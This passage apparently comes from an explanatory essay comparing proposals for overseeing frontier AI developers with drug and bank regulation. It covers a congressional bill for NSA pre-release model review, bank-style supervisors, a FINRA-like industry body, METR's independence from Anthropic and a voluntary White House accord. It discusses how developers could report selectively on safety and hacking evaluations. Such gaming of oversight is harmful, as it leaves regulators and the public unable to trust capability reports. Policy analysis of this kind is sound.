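Their analysis also identifies a safeguard in drug regulation that AI lacks and could copy. A drug company has to register a product before testing it on people in the United States, and the regulator sees the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company does. That makes it much harder to run ten trials and report one. Enforcement is patchy, though. Of 85 follow-up studies promised for drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 five years later.

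A bill now before Congress would make AI regulation more like drug regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Before release, developers would have to give the National Security Agency their strongest models, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review them, which could be extended by another 30. In the invented example of M, elicitation alone took 35 days. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so a shortage of skilled testers would result in approval by default.

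Others would borrow the practice of bank supervision more than its formulas. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, wants officials who can read internal documents, interview staff, delay a release, and use their own judgment about when to step in. These officials could learn about a model's ability while only the company knew of it, which would shorten the measurement lag for unreleased models. Wills accepts that supervisors may grow too close to an industry that pays far better than government does.

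Supervisors can also be useful without knowing a model's true ability. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that bank supervisors mostly judge how well a firm manages its risks, not the risks themselves. Supervisors at an AI company could ask, for example, why it assigned ten engineers to a coding benchmark and one to a hacking test.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers an industry body under government oversight, like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board, and its staff would examine models that companies use only internally. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow a government agency to do. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws the narrower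 lesson from finance that such bodies can be part of regulation but can't replace public oversight. A draft executive order to create such a body has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, though Clubic reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the parallel outright, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The point about authority is the most damaging, because a bank can't make its examiners leave and doesn't employ the people who decide how long they stay.

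Even examiners with legal powers miss problems. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 such examiners at American agencies in 2022. The following spring, three of the four largest bank failures in the country's history happened within weeks of each other. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026) uses these failures to ask whether the whole supervisory system works.

For now, the main American commitment is voluntary. In September 2026 six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly, so a developer could pass the audit and still publish only one hacking result out of ten.
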